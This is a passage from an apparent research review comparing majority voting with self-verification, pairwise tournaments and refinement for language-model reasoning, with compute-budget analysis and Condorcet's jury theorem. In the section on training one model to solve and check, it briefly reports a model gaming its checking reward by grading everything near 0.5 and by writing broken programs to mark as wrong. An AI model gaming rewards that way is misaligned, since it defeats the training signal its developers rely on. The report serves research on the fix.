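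$$\Lambda > \frac{\rho(v_m)}{\rho(v_c)}$$

Suppose answers with three votes out of four are right 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1) and answers with one vote are right 10% of the time (odds of 1 to 9). The first odds are 36 times the second, so a checker's approval of the one-vote answer should overturn the vote only if its likelihood ratio, the rate at which it approves correct answers divided by the rate at which it approves wrong ones, is more than 36. A checker that approves 95% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones has a ratio of only 1.6, so its approval should almost never overturn such a vote.

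In that paper's experiments, small open models answered each question four times, with a single checking call when the answers disagreed. When each model checked its own answers, accuracy was lower than with majority voting by 3.3 points on GSM8K, 2.3 on MATH and 2.2 on JEEBench, a set of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Using a stronger model as the checker, with the same prompt and candidate answers, gained 5.0, 5.9 and 3.5 points. The condition predicted both outcomes, using thresholds fixed in advance on separate data.

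The checks by Zhao and colleagues were far more thorough. Using 20 checks per solution on 120 solutions to six older AIME problems, they rejected 7% of the correct solutions and accepted 7% of the wrong ones. A correct solution was therefore about 13 times as likely to pass as a wrong one. When they didn't first rewrite the solutions as lemmas and proofs, the error rates were 11% and 12%, which lowers the ratio to about 7. For GPT-4's one-word verdicts, which caught 15.6% of its errors on GSM8K, the ratio was about 1.2. So the disagreement over whether models can check themselves is partly about how much work goes into each check.

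Stricter rules for when a model's verdict can override the vote are not enough by themselves. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested such a rule with open reasoning models on competition mathematics. The model judged each of the five leading answers four times, and overruled the vote only if it rejected the winning answer every time and accepted exactly one alternative every time. This raised accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. In their main experiment, the correct answer was among the 16 samples in only 43% of the cases where the vote was wrong, so even perfect selection from the samples would have left most of the errors.

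*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) shows that a good check can make a difference when correct samples are in the minority. On Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, a verifier selected a correct answer in 92.9% of these cases, compared with 38.8% for voting. When correct samples were in the majority, both methods were right about 99% of the time. The verifier was trained separately, so this is not self-verification.

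On GSM8K, the verifier also did better in the minority cases (38.3% against 19.3%) but worse in the majority cases (92.7% against 99.7%). There were more than twice as many majority cases, so its gain of about 27 questions was mostly offset by a loss of about 23. A check that can find rare correct answers may therefore add little overall if it also overrules correct votes.

### Comparing solutions in pairs

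The tie-breaks that decided the MATH result point to a general weakness of scoring solutions one at a time. A lenient checker gives nearly everything a high score, so the ranking depends on noise. In one programming problem from *V1*, Qwen3-4B gave 12 of its 16 solutions the maximum grade of 10, and the one selected was too slow for large inputs. In another, the only correct solution got 8 while a wrong one got 10. In both cases, the same model found a correct solution when it compared solutions side by side.

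Singh and colleagues connect this to the statistics of choice. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into a ranking, each item $i$ has a hidden quality $\theta_i$, and

$$\Pr(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}}$$

This probability depends only on the difference $\theta_i - \theta_j$. Adding the same amount to every quality leaves it unchanged, so comparisons can show which solution is better but not how good either is in absolute terms. This is the basis for the paper's claim that isolated grades lack a common scale. The argument seems stronger for essays than for mathematics, where correctness is a fixed standard and an ideal checker would give every correct solution a 10. The bunched grades are better evidence that real models lack a common scale.

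Their Swiss-style tournament gives every solution at least two opponents and then concentrates on close matches between solutions that have not met, because a match between the leader and an obvious failure would add little. A solution's score is its win rate, weighted by the margin of each result:

$$\mu_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}v_{ij}}{\sum_j w_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \max\left(\frac{|r_i-r_j|}{9},\ 0.1\right)$$

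Here $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the grades from 1 to 10 that the two solutions receive in their match, and $v_{ij}$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. A solution that wins one match by 9 to 3 and loses another by 6 to 7 scores 0.86, although it won only half its matches. With 48 comparisons among 16 solutions, GPT-OSS-20B reached 76.3% on LiveCodeBench-v6, a set of recent programming problems, compared with 72.5% when the pairs were chosen at random.

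Pairwise checking did clearly better than pointwise checking. On CodeContests, another programming benchmark, it raised the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B from 66.1% to 73.3% and that of Qwen3-4B from 39.4% to 46.1%. On HMMT, a mathematics competition, the gains were 10.0 and 6.7 points, or about three and two problems. When both methods used 64 calls in total, including those that wrote the solutions, Qwen3-4B averaged about 45% on the programming benchmarks with pairwise checks and about 33% with pointwise ones.

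However, *V1* does not compare its method with majority voting. Singh and colleagues exclude voting because it works only where answers are objective, as in mathematics, but two of their benchmarks, AIME and HMMT, are mathematics competitions whose answers a program can count. Their results show that comparing solutions in pairs works better than grading each one alone, but not whether 16 solutions and 48 comparisons work better than a majority vote over 64 solutions.

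Guan and Du did test their method against voting. The method also uses a tournament, in which several prompts compare two solutions on different aspects, such as logic or units, and the majority decides the match. It got the best result in 14 of 15 combinations of model and task, ahead of voting and two other selection methods. But the vote used only the eight original samples. The tournament used the same eight and then played seven matches, asking about each aspect twice, once with the solutions in each order. With five aspects, that is 70 more calls.

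The judge was also a separate model, though not always a stronger one. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions, and GPT-5 mini judged GPT-5.2's. For those two solvers, the gains are unlikely to come from the judge being more capable.

Tournaments also have theoretical support. Guan and Du summarise a proof that the failure rate of a knockout tournament can approach zero with enough computing. The main conditions are that the model sometimes produces a correct solution and that its comparisons are better than chance. If it prefers the correct solution over a wrong one 60% of the time, the majority of 101 independent comparisons would be right about 98% of the time, and a single correct solution among eight would survive all three rounds about 94% of the time. Majority voting has no such guarantee, because it also needs the correct answer to be the most common one.

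Comparing answers helps only if the model picks the correct one more often than chance on the problem at hand. Repeating a comparison and taking the majority is also a vote, so it raises accuracy when the model usually picks correctly and lowers it when the model usually picks wrongly. Zhao and colleagues saw both effects in a test they built from difficult cases left over from their experiments. Given one correct and one wrong solution, GPT-4o picked the correct one 43.2% of the time with a single comparison and 35.4% with a majority of five. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, improved from 84.5% to 92%.

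### Training one model to solve and check

If weak judgement is the obstacle, training may remove it. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems by reinforcement learning to do both jobs at once. For each problem the model wrote four solutions and made four comparisons between solutions from the same round of training. A solution earned a reward if it passed every test. Those tests also showed which solutions were correct, so the comparisons could earn rewards too:

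$$r_{\text{verif}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i\in\{A,B\}} \mathbb{1}(|v_i-y_i|\le 0.2)\,(1-|v_i-y_i|)$$

In this formula, $v_i$ is the grade for solution $i$, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and $y_i$ is 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The model gets a reward for this comparison only when $v_i$ is within 0.2 of $y_i$. Without that limit, the model learned to grade every solution near 0.5, which is never badly wrong but does not distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones.

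A second problem was that the model could earn easy checking rewards by writing empty or obviously broken programs and marking them as wrong. Singh and colleagues prevented this by excluding pairs in which both solutions were wrong.

This training improved both skills. With 16 solutions per problem, the model scored 53.9% on LiveCodeBench-v5, compared with 47.4% for a version trained and tested with pointwise checks. Its single answers also scored 2.7 to 8.7 points higher across three programming benchmarks than those of a model that had used all eight outputs per problem to write solutions. So practice at checking can make a model better at solving, which would also help a vote among its answers. The experiment covered only one small model and one subject.

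### Code, proofs and long answers

Checking has its clearest advantage over voting when answers can't be grouped by exact matching, although voting is still possible for some of these tasks. For code, one can run all the sampled programs on the same inputs, group those that give the same outputs, and choose a program from the largest group. This requires a safe way to run the programs, but one doesn't need to know the correct outputs.

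The weakness of comparing outputs is that programs can agree on the available inputs but differ on others, or differ in speed, like the slow solution that Qwen3-4B graded too highly. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) says it uses self-verification in competitive programming because comparing outputs is inadequate.

Changes to large existing programs are even harder to group. Singh and colleagues tested self-verification on SWE-bench Lite, which contains 300 real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight candidate patches for each issue and then judged them without running any code. Taking the first patch resolved 26.3% of the issues, pointwise checks 28.3% and pairwise checks 33.3%. In one failure, the model preferred an elaborate two-file patch to a short, correct one, perhaps because the longer patch looked more thorough.

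Majority voting is almost no help in choosing between proofs, because every attempt to prove a given theorem ends with the same statement. The only useful evidence is whether the steps are valid. Zhao and colleagues tested a closely related skill with solutions that reached the right answer despite fatal errors. GPT-4o recognised 22.2% of these as flawed, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 33.3% and o1-preview 80%. Self-checking was therefore a poor option for proofs by ordinary models in 2024, but it already looked promising for o1-preview, a reasoning model. DeepSeek later trained a model specifically to check its own proofs.

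For summaries and other long answers, the best-known adaptation of voting is universal self-consistency, in which the model picks the most consistent of its own responses. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, reasoned that a model can judge agreement more easily than correctness. With eight samples, PaLM 2-L scored 90.2% on GSM8K using this method and 90.4% using ordinary voting. In two tests on code, the method, which doesn't run the programs, came within 0.2 points of the best result from grouping them by their outputs. It also raised PaLM 2-L's score for truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, from 62.1% to 67.7%.

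The method lacks several advantages of a real count. All the responses have to fit into one prompt, and accuracy on GSM8K fell when the number of samples rose from 8 to 16, possibly because models count poorly over long texts. The method outputs a choice but no agreement rate, so users lose a signal of how far to trust it. It also needs an extra call, which added between 7% and 18% to the running time in a later test with ten samples (Oh and Lee, 2026, *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*).

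Smaller models may not even identify the majority answer. In the same test, Llama-3.1-8B chose a response with the most common answer on 86.2% of GSM8K questions, compared with 83.7% for a random choice. Its accuracy was also 86.2%, six points below an ordinary vote.

Oh and Lee's alternative, latent self-consistency, adds six special tokens to the end of each response and uses the model's internal values at those positions as a numerical summary of the response's meaning. Oh and Lee train only these tokens, so that summaries are similar when the answers match and dissimilar when they differ. The method then selects the response whose summary is most similar to the others. It adds less than 1% to the running time and also measures agreement, though less reliably than a vote count does on short answers. *ModeX* (2026) has the same aim but uses a graph of the sampled texts, and it needs no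 separate evaluator.

On long-answer tasks, the new method selected a response from the most common group 92.4% of the time, compared with 79.6% for universal self-consistency. But its average score on those tasks was less than one point higher for each of the three models. It also needs access to the model's internals, which users of commercial models usually lack.

The small gain suggests that for long answers the most common response is often not much better than the others. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues found something similar with summaries of government reports. Choosing the most consistent summary raised the score for word overlap with an expert's version from 38.8 to 40.2, and choosing the most detailed one raised it to 42.4. The measure may favour longer summaries, but here a simple judgement of quality improved the score more than agreement did.

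## Which is better when checking is paid for from the same budget

Every check uses compute that could have gone into further attempts at the question. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) quantified this trade-off and used it to compare voting with checking across several models. Voting did better at small and moderate budgets, and checking overtook it only after extra votes stopped helping. Later tests at matched budgets mostly found the same, with one prominent exception.

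### What a check costs in votes

A model with $P$ parameters does about $2P$ arithmetic operations for each token it writes. If a solution takes $T_S$ tokens and a check takes $T_V$, then $S$ solutions with $V$ checks each take $2P(T_S S + T_V S V)$ operations. The same model does both jobs, so dividing by the cost of one solution, $2PT_S$, gives

$$C = S(1 + \lambda V), \qquad \lambda = T_V/T_S$$

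Here $C$ is the total compute, measured in solutions, and $\lambda$ is the length of a check relative to a solution. Voting uses no checks, so $C = S$ for a vote among $S$ solutions. If a check is twice as long as a solution, generating eight solutions and checking each one 32 times takes as much compute as a vote among $8 \times (1 + 2 \times 32) = 520$ solutions.

The formula leaves out the compute used for reading, although a checker has to read the question and the solution before it writes anything. Singhi and colleagues took $\lambda$ from their length limits of 2,048 tokens for a trained checker and 1,024 for a solution. If the checks usually stopped well short of their limit, they used less compute than the formula gives.

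### Equal solutions and equal compute

Their main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B on 128 problems from MATH, with up to 256 solutions per problem and up to 32 checks per solution. The checker was a copy of the same model, fine-tuned on checks that GPT-4o had written with access to the correct solutions. They used best-of-N selection, scoring each solution by the checker's average probability of a "yes" verdict.

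Checking needed 8 times as much compute as voting to catch up with it, although it looked far better when the two were compared at equal numbers of solutions. With 32 checks per solution, it matched voting with a quarter as many solutions. But each checked solution took 65 times as much compute as one used only for voting, so the total was about 16 times as high. Settings with fewer checks presumably used less compute, since the overall figure was lower.

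The table gives the results for each model and benchmark. Both multiples compare the compute used for checking with the compute voting needed to reach either the same accuracy or its own best accuracy.

| Model and benchmark | Checker | Compute to match voting | Gain over voting's best | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | trained | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | trained | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
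| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | trained | 16× | almost double | 256× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | untrained | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, GPQA-Diamond | untrained | not stated | 2.5% | 256× |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | untrained | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

Voting with Llama-3.1-8B stopped improving on MATH at around 128 solutions. Beyond that point, even a check that helps only a little is a better use of the budget than more votes. The large gains that Zhao and colleagues found also come from this range.

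The three rows in which the model had no special training as a checker are closest to self-verification. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, needed the smallest increase in compute to beat voting. But its solutions and checks could each run to 32,768 tokens, so even a fourfold increase takes a lot of compute.

On MATH, a small trained checker, Llama-3.1-8B, matched the accuracy of an untrained one with up to 16 times less compute. Most settings needed at least 32 checks per solution to do well, which suggests that single checks were unreliable. A more accurate checker should need fewer checks, so checking would overtake voting at a smaller budget.

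Checking helped most on hard problems. On the hardest level of MATH, it scored up to 30% higher than voting in relative terms (for example, 26% instead of 20%). On easy problems the most common answer is usually right already, so checking can fix little. The near-doubling on AIME 2024 fits this pattern, although a model of this size solves few AIME problems, so the increase may be only a handful of problems.

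For someone who has decided to use checks, Singhi and colleagues also worked out how to divide the budget. They found the best number of solutions and the best number of checks at each budget, then fitted a power law to each:

$$S_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{0.57}, \qquad V_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{0.39}$$

With 100 times the budget, the best plan has about 14 times as many solutions and 6 times as many checks per solution. The two exponents add up to 0.96. Their sum should be roughly 1 because the total cost is nearly proportional to $S \times V$ when checks dominate it. The exponents were 0.75 and 0.32 for Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.69 and 0.43 for Llama-3.3-70B. In all three cases, the number of solutions should grow faster than the number of checks per solution.

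### Whether gains of 2 or 3 percent mean anything

If the gains are in percentage points, a 2.5% gain is less than one problem on the 30-problem AIME 2025 and between one and two questions on the 64 GPQA questions in the study. The 1.7% gain on MATH is about two problems out of 128.

In Mirzaei's tests on 150 mathematics questions, the typical standard error of a difference between two methods was 2.6 points. If the same variability applied to Singhi and colleagues' tests, the 95% intervals would be about ±5.5 points for 128 problems, ±8 for 64 and ±11 for 30. None of the gains stated in points would be distinguishable from zero, though the 5.4-point gain would come close.

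All six comparisons point the same way, which is better evidence than any one of them. But each peak for checking was the best of many combinations of solutions and checks (up to 54 for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH), while voting had only nine possible sizes, and picking from a longer list favours checking. The compute multiples are also rough, because where an accuracy curve is nearly flat, the results on one or two problems can shift the crossing point a long way. The finding that checking needed several times the compute to catch up is still fairly secure.

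### Small models at equal token counts

Mirzaei also compared voting with several methods, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. Mirzaei used a pool of 16 chains per question to plot voting accuracy against output tokens, then compared each method's accuracy with that of voting at the number of tokens the method was measured to use.

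In 36 comparisons, no method was reliably better than voting. Voting was reliably better in ten, all of which involved the model judging or rewriting its own work. Only two of those ten differences remained significant after a correction for all 36 comparisons. With the 7B model on MATH-500, three rounds of Self-Refine scored 66.7%, while voting with the same number of tokens scored 73.0%.

Choosing among samples improved with model size, but rewriting did not. Mirzaei had each model pick the best of eight samples and compared its choice with a majority vote over the same eight. At 1.5B, the model's choice was 8.0 and 11.3 points worse than the vote on the two benchmarks. At 7B, it was 2.0 and 1.3 points worse, gaps too small to distinguish from zero. The larger model mostly caught up by agreeing with the majority more often, and its choice still required a ninth call that gained nothing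 over the vote.

A length limit can reverse a result like this. Mirzaei stopped every output at 1,024 tokens, which cut off some MATH-500 solutions before they reached an answer. The 7B model's choice scored 2.4 points below voting on the same budget across all the questions, but 2.7 points above it on the 109 that every method finished. Those were the shorter and easier questions, so neither figure settles which method is better.

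Checking only when the samples disagree, as in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, reduces the tokens used for checking. On GSM8K, this rule skipped the check on 74% of questions, so the stronger checker added 44% to the token count, compared with 168% if it had checked every question. On JEEBench, where the samples nearly always disagreed, it added 100%.

The stronger checker's gains of 3.5 to 5.9 points lack a comparison with a vote on the same budget, which would allow up to eight samples. The fourth sample added only 0.6 to 1.4 points, so four more would probably not have closed the gap. The missing comparison hardly matters for self-checking, which did worse than a four-sample vote even though the vote used a smaller budget.

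### Checking each step of a proof

Sometimes a system can decline a question when it is unsure. Its coverage is the share of questions it answers, and its precision is the share of those answers that are right. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) compared checking with voting on coverage and precision, using 100 questions from GPQA.

In the main setup, Qwen3-14B solved the problem and gpt-oss-20b rewrote the solution as a series of small steps, each with a stated justification. Qwen3-14B then judged the steps. After some attempts at repair, the system gave an answer only if every step passed. A voting system can also withhold an answer unless enough samples agree.

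The system wrote 44,761 tokens and read 71,628 per question, while a single ordinary solution required writing 5,284 and reading 795. The same budget would allow about 8 votes if only output tokens count, or 19 if input tokens count equally. The table shows the outcomes per 100 questions, with the figures for proof checking averaged over three runs.

| Method | Output tokens, relative | All tokens, relative | Answered | Right | Wrong | Precision |
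|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 35 | 30.7 | 4.3 | 87.6% |
| 8 votes | 0.94 | 0.42 | 35 | 29 | 6 | 82.9% |
| 19 votes | 2.24 | 0.99 | 47 | 40 | 7 | 85.1% |
| 30 votes | 3.54 | 1.57 | 41 | 38 | 3 | 92.7% |

All the voting rows require unanimity. At 35% coverage, proof checking was 4.8 points more precise than the vote of eight, with a 95% interval from −8.2 to 18.5. The data are compatible with either a large advantage or a moderate disadvantage for checking.

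The vote of 30 did better on both measures, reaching 92.7% precision at 41% coverage for 1.57 times the total tokens. But this result depends on how the vote treats samples that contain no answer. The vote of eight counts them as disagreement, while the other two votes ignore them. If the vote of 30 also counts them as disagreement, it has 82.9% precision at 35% coverage, the same as the vote of eight. When it ignores them, two of its 41 answers rest on only three or four usable samples.

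A second setup used Qwen3-14B in every role, which makes it closer to self-verification. It had 75.4% precision at 30.5% coverage, below the eight-vote result on both measures. The main setup's stronger result may therefore be partly due to its use of a second model, although the runs varied a good deal.

Poor engineering probably limited the checker. Of 300 attempts in the main setup, 112 ended in an execution error, nearly always because the process had stalled. A more reliable version might answer more questions without losing precision. The system also accepted about half of its answers only after adding an assumption, such as a choice of units. Without those answers, its precision was 96.3%, at 18% coverage.

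Unlike a vote, the system also returns a proof that a reader can inspect. To check these proofs, Gupta and colleagues gave all 105 that the system had accepted to a GPT-family model, without the answer key. It accepted 71, and in 25 cases it rejected a proof whose final answer was correct. This auditor was given shortened proofs and may have made mistakes, and no person reviewed its verdicts. Still, a proof evidently can't be relied on just because the system's own judges accepted it.

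### Successive refinement and its token budget

The exception is Sharma and Chopra, who found that refining an answer over successive attempts nearly always beat sampling independent chains. They gave every step and every chain the same limit of 4,096 tokens, which equalizes the maximum but not the number of tokens used. A step that confirms an earlier answer may stop early, in which case refinement used fewer tokens than the limit implies.

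The rule does not count the tokens each step rereads, which favours refinement. Each step receives the earlier reasoning as input. If every step fills its allowance and reads everything before it, the second step reads 4,096 tokens, the third reads 8,192, and all six together read 61,440. In general, $n$ steps read $(n-1)/2$ tokens for each token they write. If reading a token took as much compute as writing one, six steps would use as much compute as 21 independent chains. They use less when the server stores its calculations for text it has already processed, as many do.

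Counting rereading against the budget would probably not explain the largest leads of successive steps over independent chains. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-235B scored 23.3% with three independent chains and 36.7% with nine, so 21 chains would be unlikely to reach the 76.7% it scored with six successive steps. But on GPQA-Diamond, six steps led by only 1 to 3 points for four of the five models, and the extra chains might have closed that gap.

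Some of the leads are also uncertain because each AIME exam has only 30 problems. GPT-OSS-120B with six steps scored 66.7% on AIME 2024 in the main results, but at most 56.7% in the same setting in a second set of results comparing ways to weight the vote. The independent chains scored 56.7%.

The short token limit and the often low starting accuracy help explain why refinement did so much better here than in Huang and colleagues' work on self-correction. The prompt also differed, since the instruction to continue the analysis and verify the approach implies a mistake less strongly than "find problems" does. The final answer came from a vote across the steps, so one bad revision at the end could not decide it.

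Sharma and Chopra ran one test that forced both methods to use their full budgets. With Qwen3-30B on GPQA-Diamond, refinement led by 6.6 to 8.9 points at budgets from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. This makes unequal token use a less likely explanation for its lead, but the budgets were still small for questions that may need several thousand tokens per attempt.

### Reasoning models with room to finish

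When reasoning models have enough tokens for each attempt, voting again does better. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 models, smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash on AIME 2025. The open models had a context of 32,000 tokens, and Gemini had no limit on its thinking. At equal numbers of solutions, up to eight, a vote among independent attempts beat a series of successive ones. Within a series, asking the model to find problems in its last response worked less well than telling it to answer again, and Qwen3's accuracy sometimes fell over successive attempts.

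They then tested three possible reasons for the gap. Neither voting over the successive answers nor using a perfect selector closed it, so the vote itself was not the main reason. The longer input was not the main reason either. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 62.2% of a set of programming problems with no extra text in its prompt and 63.2% with 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code.

The third explanation, a lack of exploration, fitted best. Successive solutions resembled one another more than independent ones did, and the models generated less reasoning before each new attempt. In one sequence, Qwen3-14B's seventh and eighth solutions contained the same false claim about sums of cubes, and both gave 147 instead of the correct answer, 735. The model's attention patterns also showed that it copied from earlier solutions, whether they were right or wrong.

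This comparison is also flawed, because it matches the number of solutions rather than the number of tokens. Later attempts used less thinking, so the sequences used fewer tokens than the votes. With equal tokens, the sequences could have run for more rounds, but it is doubtful that this would have helped, because results for several models were flat or falling. Together with Sharma and Chopra's results, this suggests that refinement is the better use of tokens when single attempts are too short to finish, and that voting is better otherwise.

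Voting can also fail to help when a model works as an agent, taking many actions to complete a task. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) took a majority vote over several runs of the best existing method with Qwen3-32B, using enough runs to match the token use of the paper's own structured reasoning method. Voting changed scores by between −0.019 and +0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the structured method scored higher on all four benchmarks. The largest gain came from voting over three runs, which raised the score from 0.313 to 0.337, compared with 0.346 for the structured method. The structured method is not a self-check, so the result is evidence against voting but doesn't show that checking would do better.

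These 2026 experiments mostly used models from 2025 or earlier. The newest models in any comparison of voting with checking covered here are Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Guan and Du tested them in tournaments but did not give voting and checking equal budgets. It is therefore still unclear whether the strongest current models should spend a fixed budget on votes or on checks.

### How the unit changes the exchange rate

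*Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) measured the same work in arithmetic operations and in time. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 wrote solutions to AIME 2025 problems, and Heimdall, a checker trained from the same model, wrote out its checks. The budget needed for one solution with two checks differed greatly between the two measures.

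| Unit | One solution and two written checks cost as much as |
|---|---|
| Calls to the model | 3 votes |
| Arithmetic operations | about 4 votes |
| Time on one GPU | about 16 votes |

The second row reflects the arithmetic needed for a check, which was about one and a half times that for a solution. The third row reflects how a GPU handles parallel work. Generating one solution took 273 seconds, and generating four took 288. Checks can't start until the solution is finished, and one solution with two checks took 825 seconds in total, compared with 783 seconds for sixteen solutions.

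When many GPUs are available, ranking the methods by elapsed time gives a different order from ranking them by total compute. A vote needs only one round of parallel work, however many samples it uses. Scoring each solution separately needs two rounds, even with thousands of checks, while six successive revisions need six. Judged only by delay, heavy checking could therefore look less demanding than refinement. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge the delay from successive revisions as a drawback of their method.

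Whether a token count includes the tokens a model reads affects the comparison. Mirzaei found that picking from eight samples took 1.25 to 1.42 input tokens for each output token, because the model had to reread all eight solutions. Voting took 0.22 to 0.37. Including input tokens increased the 3B model's deficit on MATH-500 from 14.1 to 16.8 points. Debate and self-correction also involve rereading earlier text, so they would look worse too.

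The price of checking relative to voting usually falls between the estimates from the two token counts, because providers tend to charge less for input than for output. If an input token cost a fifth as much as an output token, Gupta and colleagues' proof checker would cost as much as about 11 votes, compared with 8 when counting only output tokens and 19 when counting all tokens equally. Discounts for stored input text would bring the figure closer to 8.

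Counting calls is the crudest way to measure the budget, because a one-word verdict and a 30,000-token solution each count as one call. Singh and colleagues counted calls to compare pairwise with pointwise checks, which is reasonable when the two kinds of call are similar in length. Call counts would be a poor basis for comparing checks with votes.

A model can check a solution without writing anything. Montgomery and colleagues also trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters to read a solution and output a single score. Scoring 32 solutions added 2% to the arithmetic and 0.1% to the time. On AIME 2025, choosing the solution with the highest score reached 60.8%, voting reached 66.6%, and combining the scores with the vote counts reached 69.1%. This model is a separate, trained judge, so its success is weak evidence about self-verification, but it does show that the objection about compute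 applies to written checks and not to checking in general.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive test would use one current reasoning model, without tools or outside feedback, on problems published after its training. Answers should be easy to compare automatically, and the length limits should let nearly every attempt finish. Researchers could generate a large pool of solutions and checks for each problem, then calculate, at many budgets, the accuracy of voting, selection by checks, and voting weighted by checks. Sequences of revisions would need separate runs, starting from solutions in the same pool.

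Researchers should record the tokens each call reads and writes, the stored text it reuses, its price and its running time. They could then plot accuracy against each of these measures using the same results. They would have to use a separate set of problems to choose the number of checks, the prompts and any rule for skipping checks, so that the checker does not benefit from having more settings to try.

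The test also needs far more questions than existing tests have used. With the variability Mirzaei measured, detecting a true difference of 5 points four times out of five would take about 320 questions, and a difference of 2 points would take about 2,000. Writing 64 solutions to each of 2,000 questions and checking every solution eight times would take more than a million checks. At 5,000 tokens per call, the experiment would produce nearly 6 billion tokens, which may be why nobody has run it in this form. A smaller version could stop at budgets equal to 64 votes, since most users would have to choose between voting and checking within that range.

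## Why more votes stop helping

Once the majority answer is the one the model is most likely to give, more samples only reinforce it, whether it is right or wrong. This is why voting with Llama-3.1-8B stopped improving at around 128 solutions on MATH. One can use the model's answer probabilities to calculate the accuracy at which voting will level off.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the basic result about majority voting in 1785. It concerns a group that chooses between two options, one of which is correct. The theorem has two conditions: the voters decide independently, and each has the same probability $p$ of being right, which is above one half. For an odd number of voters $N$, the chance that the majority is right is

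$$\Pr(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{k} p^k (1-p)^{N-k}$$

If voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the chance that the majority is right rises towards 100% as the group grows. With voters who are right 60% of the time, the majority is right 75% of the time with 11 voters and 98% with 101. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the result worse. With voters who are right 40% of the time, the majority is right 25% of the time with 11 voters and 2% with 101, so it is best to use a single voter.

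The second condition is easier to meet on questions with more than two possible answers, because the right answer can then win without a majority. *Which Answers Agree?* measured how much this helps in 104 combinations of model and benchmark, using nine votes per question. The right answer won the vote a median of 5.78 percentage points more often than it won a majority.

The theorem requires the same $p$ on every question, but a model's chance of being right varies greatly from one question to the next. Its average accuracy therefore can't be used as $p$. If it could, a model that is right 68% of the time on a benchmark would approach 100% with enough votes, which real models do not do.

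### Independence within a question and correlation between questions

When a model answers a question repeatedly, it draws each chain from the same probabilities with fresh random numbers. Seeing one sample wouldn't help someone who already knew those probabilities predict the next. The samples are therefore independent for a fixed question and prompt, as Condorcet's first condition requires.

Samples become correlated when questions of different difficulty are pooled. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 10% of the time on the other half. On a question picked at random, a single sample is right 50% of the time. But if the first sample is right, the question is probably easy, so a second sample is right 82% of the time, even though the first has no influence on it.

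In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this account is enough to explain why wrong answers agree. Five open-weight Qwen and Gemma models answered questions from GPQA-Diamond and AIME in four runs of 32 samples each. For every run in which a wrong answer won, the researchers estimated the model's answer probabilities for that question from its other runs, then simulated independent votes with those probabilities. The simulated votes agreed on wrong answers about as much as the real ones did in all ten combinations of model and benchmark.

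Ignoring the differences between questions made voting look far more reliable than it was. In older data from GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, a wrong answer won the vote in 42–60% of runs on GPQA-Diamond. A simulation that gave every question the same average accuracy predicted that this would happen in at most 0.6% of runs in three of the four cases and 8.8% in the fourth.

The GPT-4.1 data contain a possible exception. Independent draws reproduced 81–93% of the agreement on GPQA-Diamond but only 59–78% on AIME. However, 53 people collected those samples, each with their own prompts, so the answer probabilities could differ between runs of the same question. When Zhang and colleagues allowed for this, the simulation more than accounted for the missing agreement. The different prompts are a likely explanation, although these data cannot rule out that the GPT-4.1 models themselves behave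 differently.

Independence therefore holds well for samples from one model with one prompt. The second condition fails, but only on some questions.

### The limit with unlimited samples

Let $p_i(a)$ be the probability that a single sample on question $i$ ends in answer $a$. As the number of samples grows, the share of votes for each answer approaches its probability. The winner is then the answer with the highest probability, called the modal answer. If the modal answer is correct, the chance that the vote is right approaches 100%, and if it is wrong, that chance approaches zero. For a test of $M$ questions with correct answers $y_i$, accuracy therefore approaches the share of questions whose modal answer is correct:

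$$\lim_{N\to\infty} \text{accuracy}_N = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\!\left(\arg\max_a p_i(a) = y_i\right)$$

If two answers are exactly tied for first place, the vote remains a coin toss however many samples it uses.

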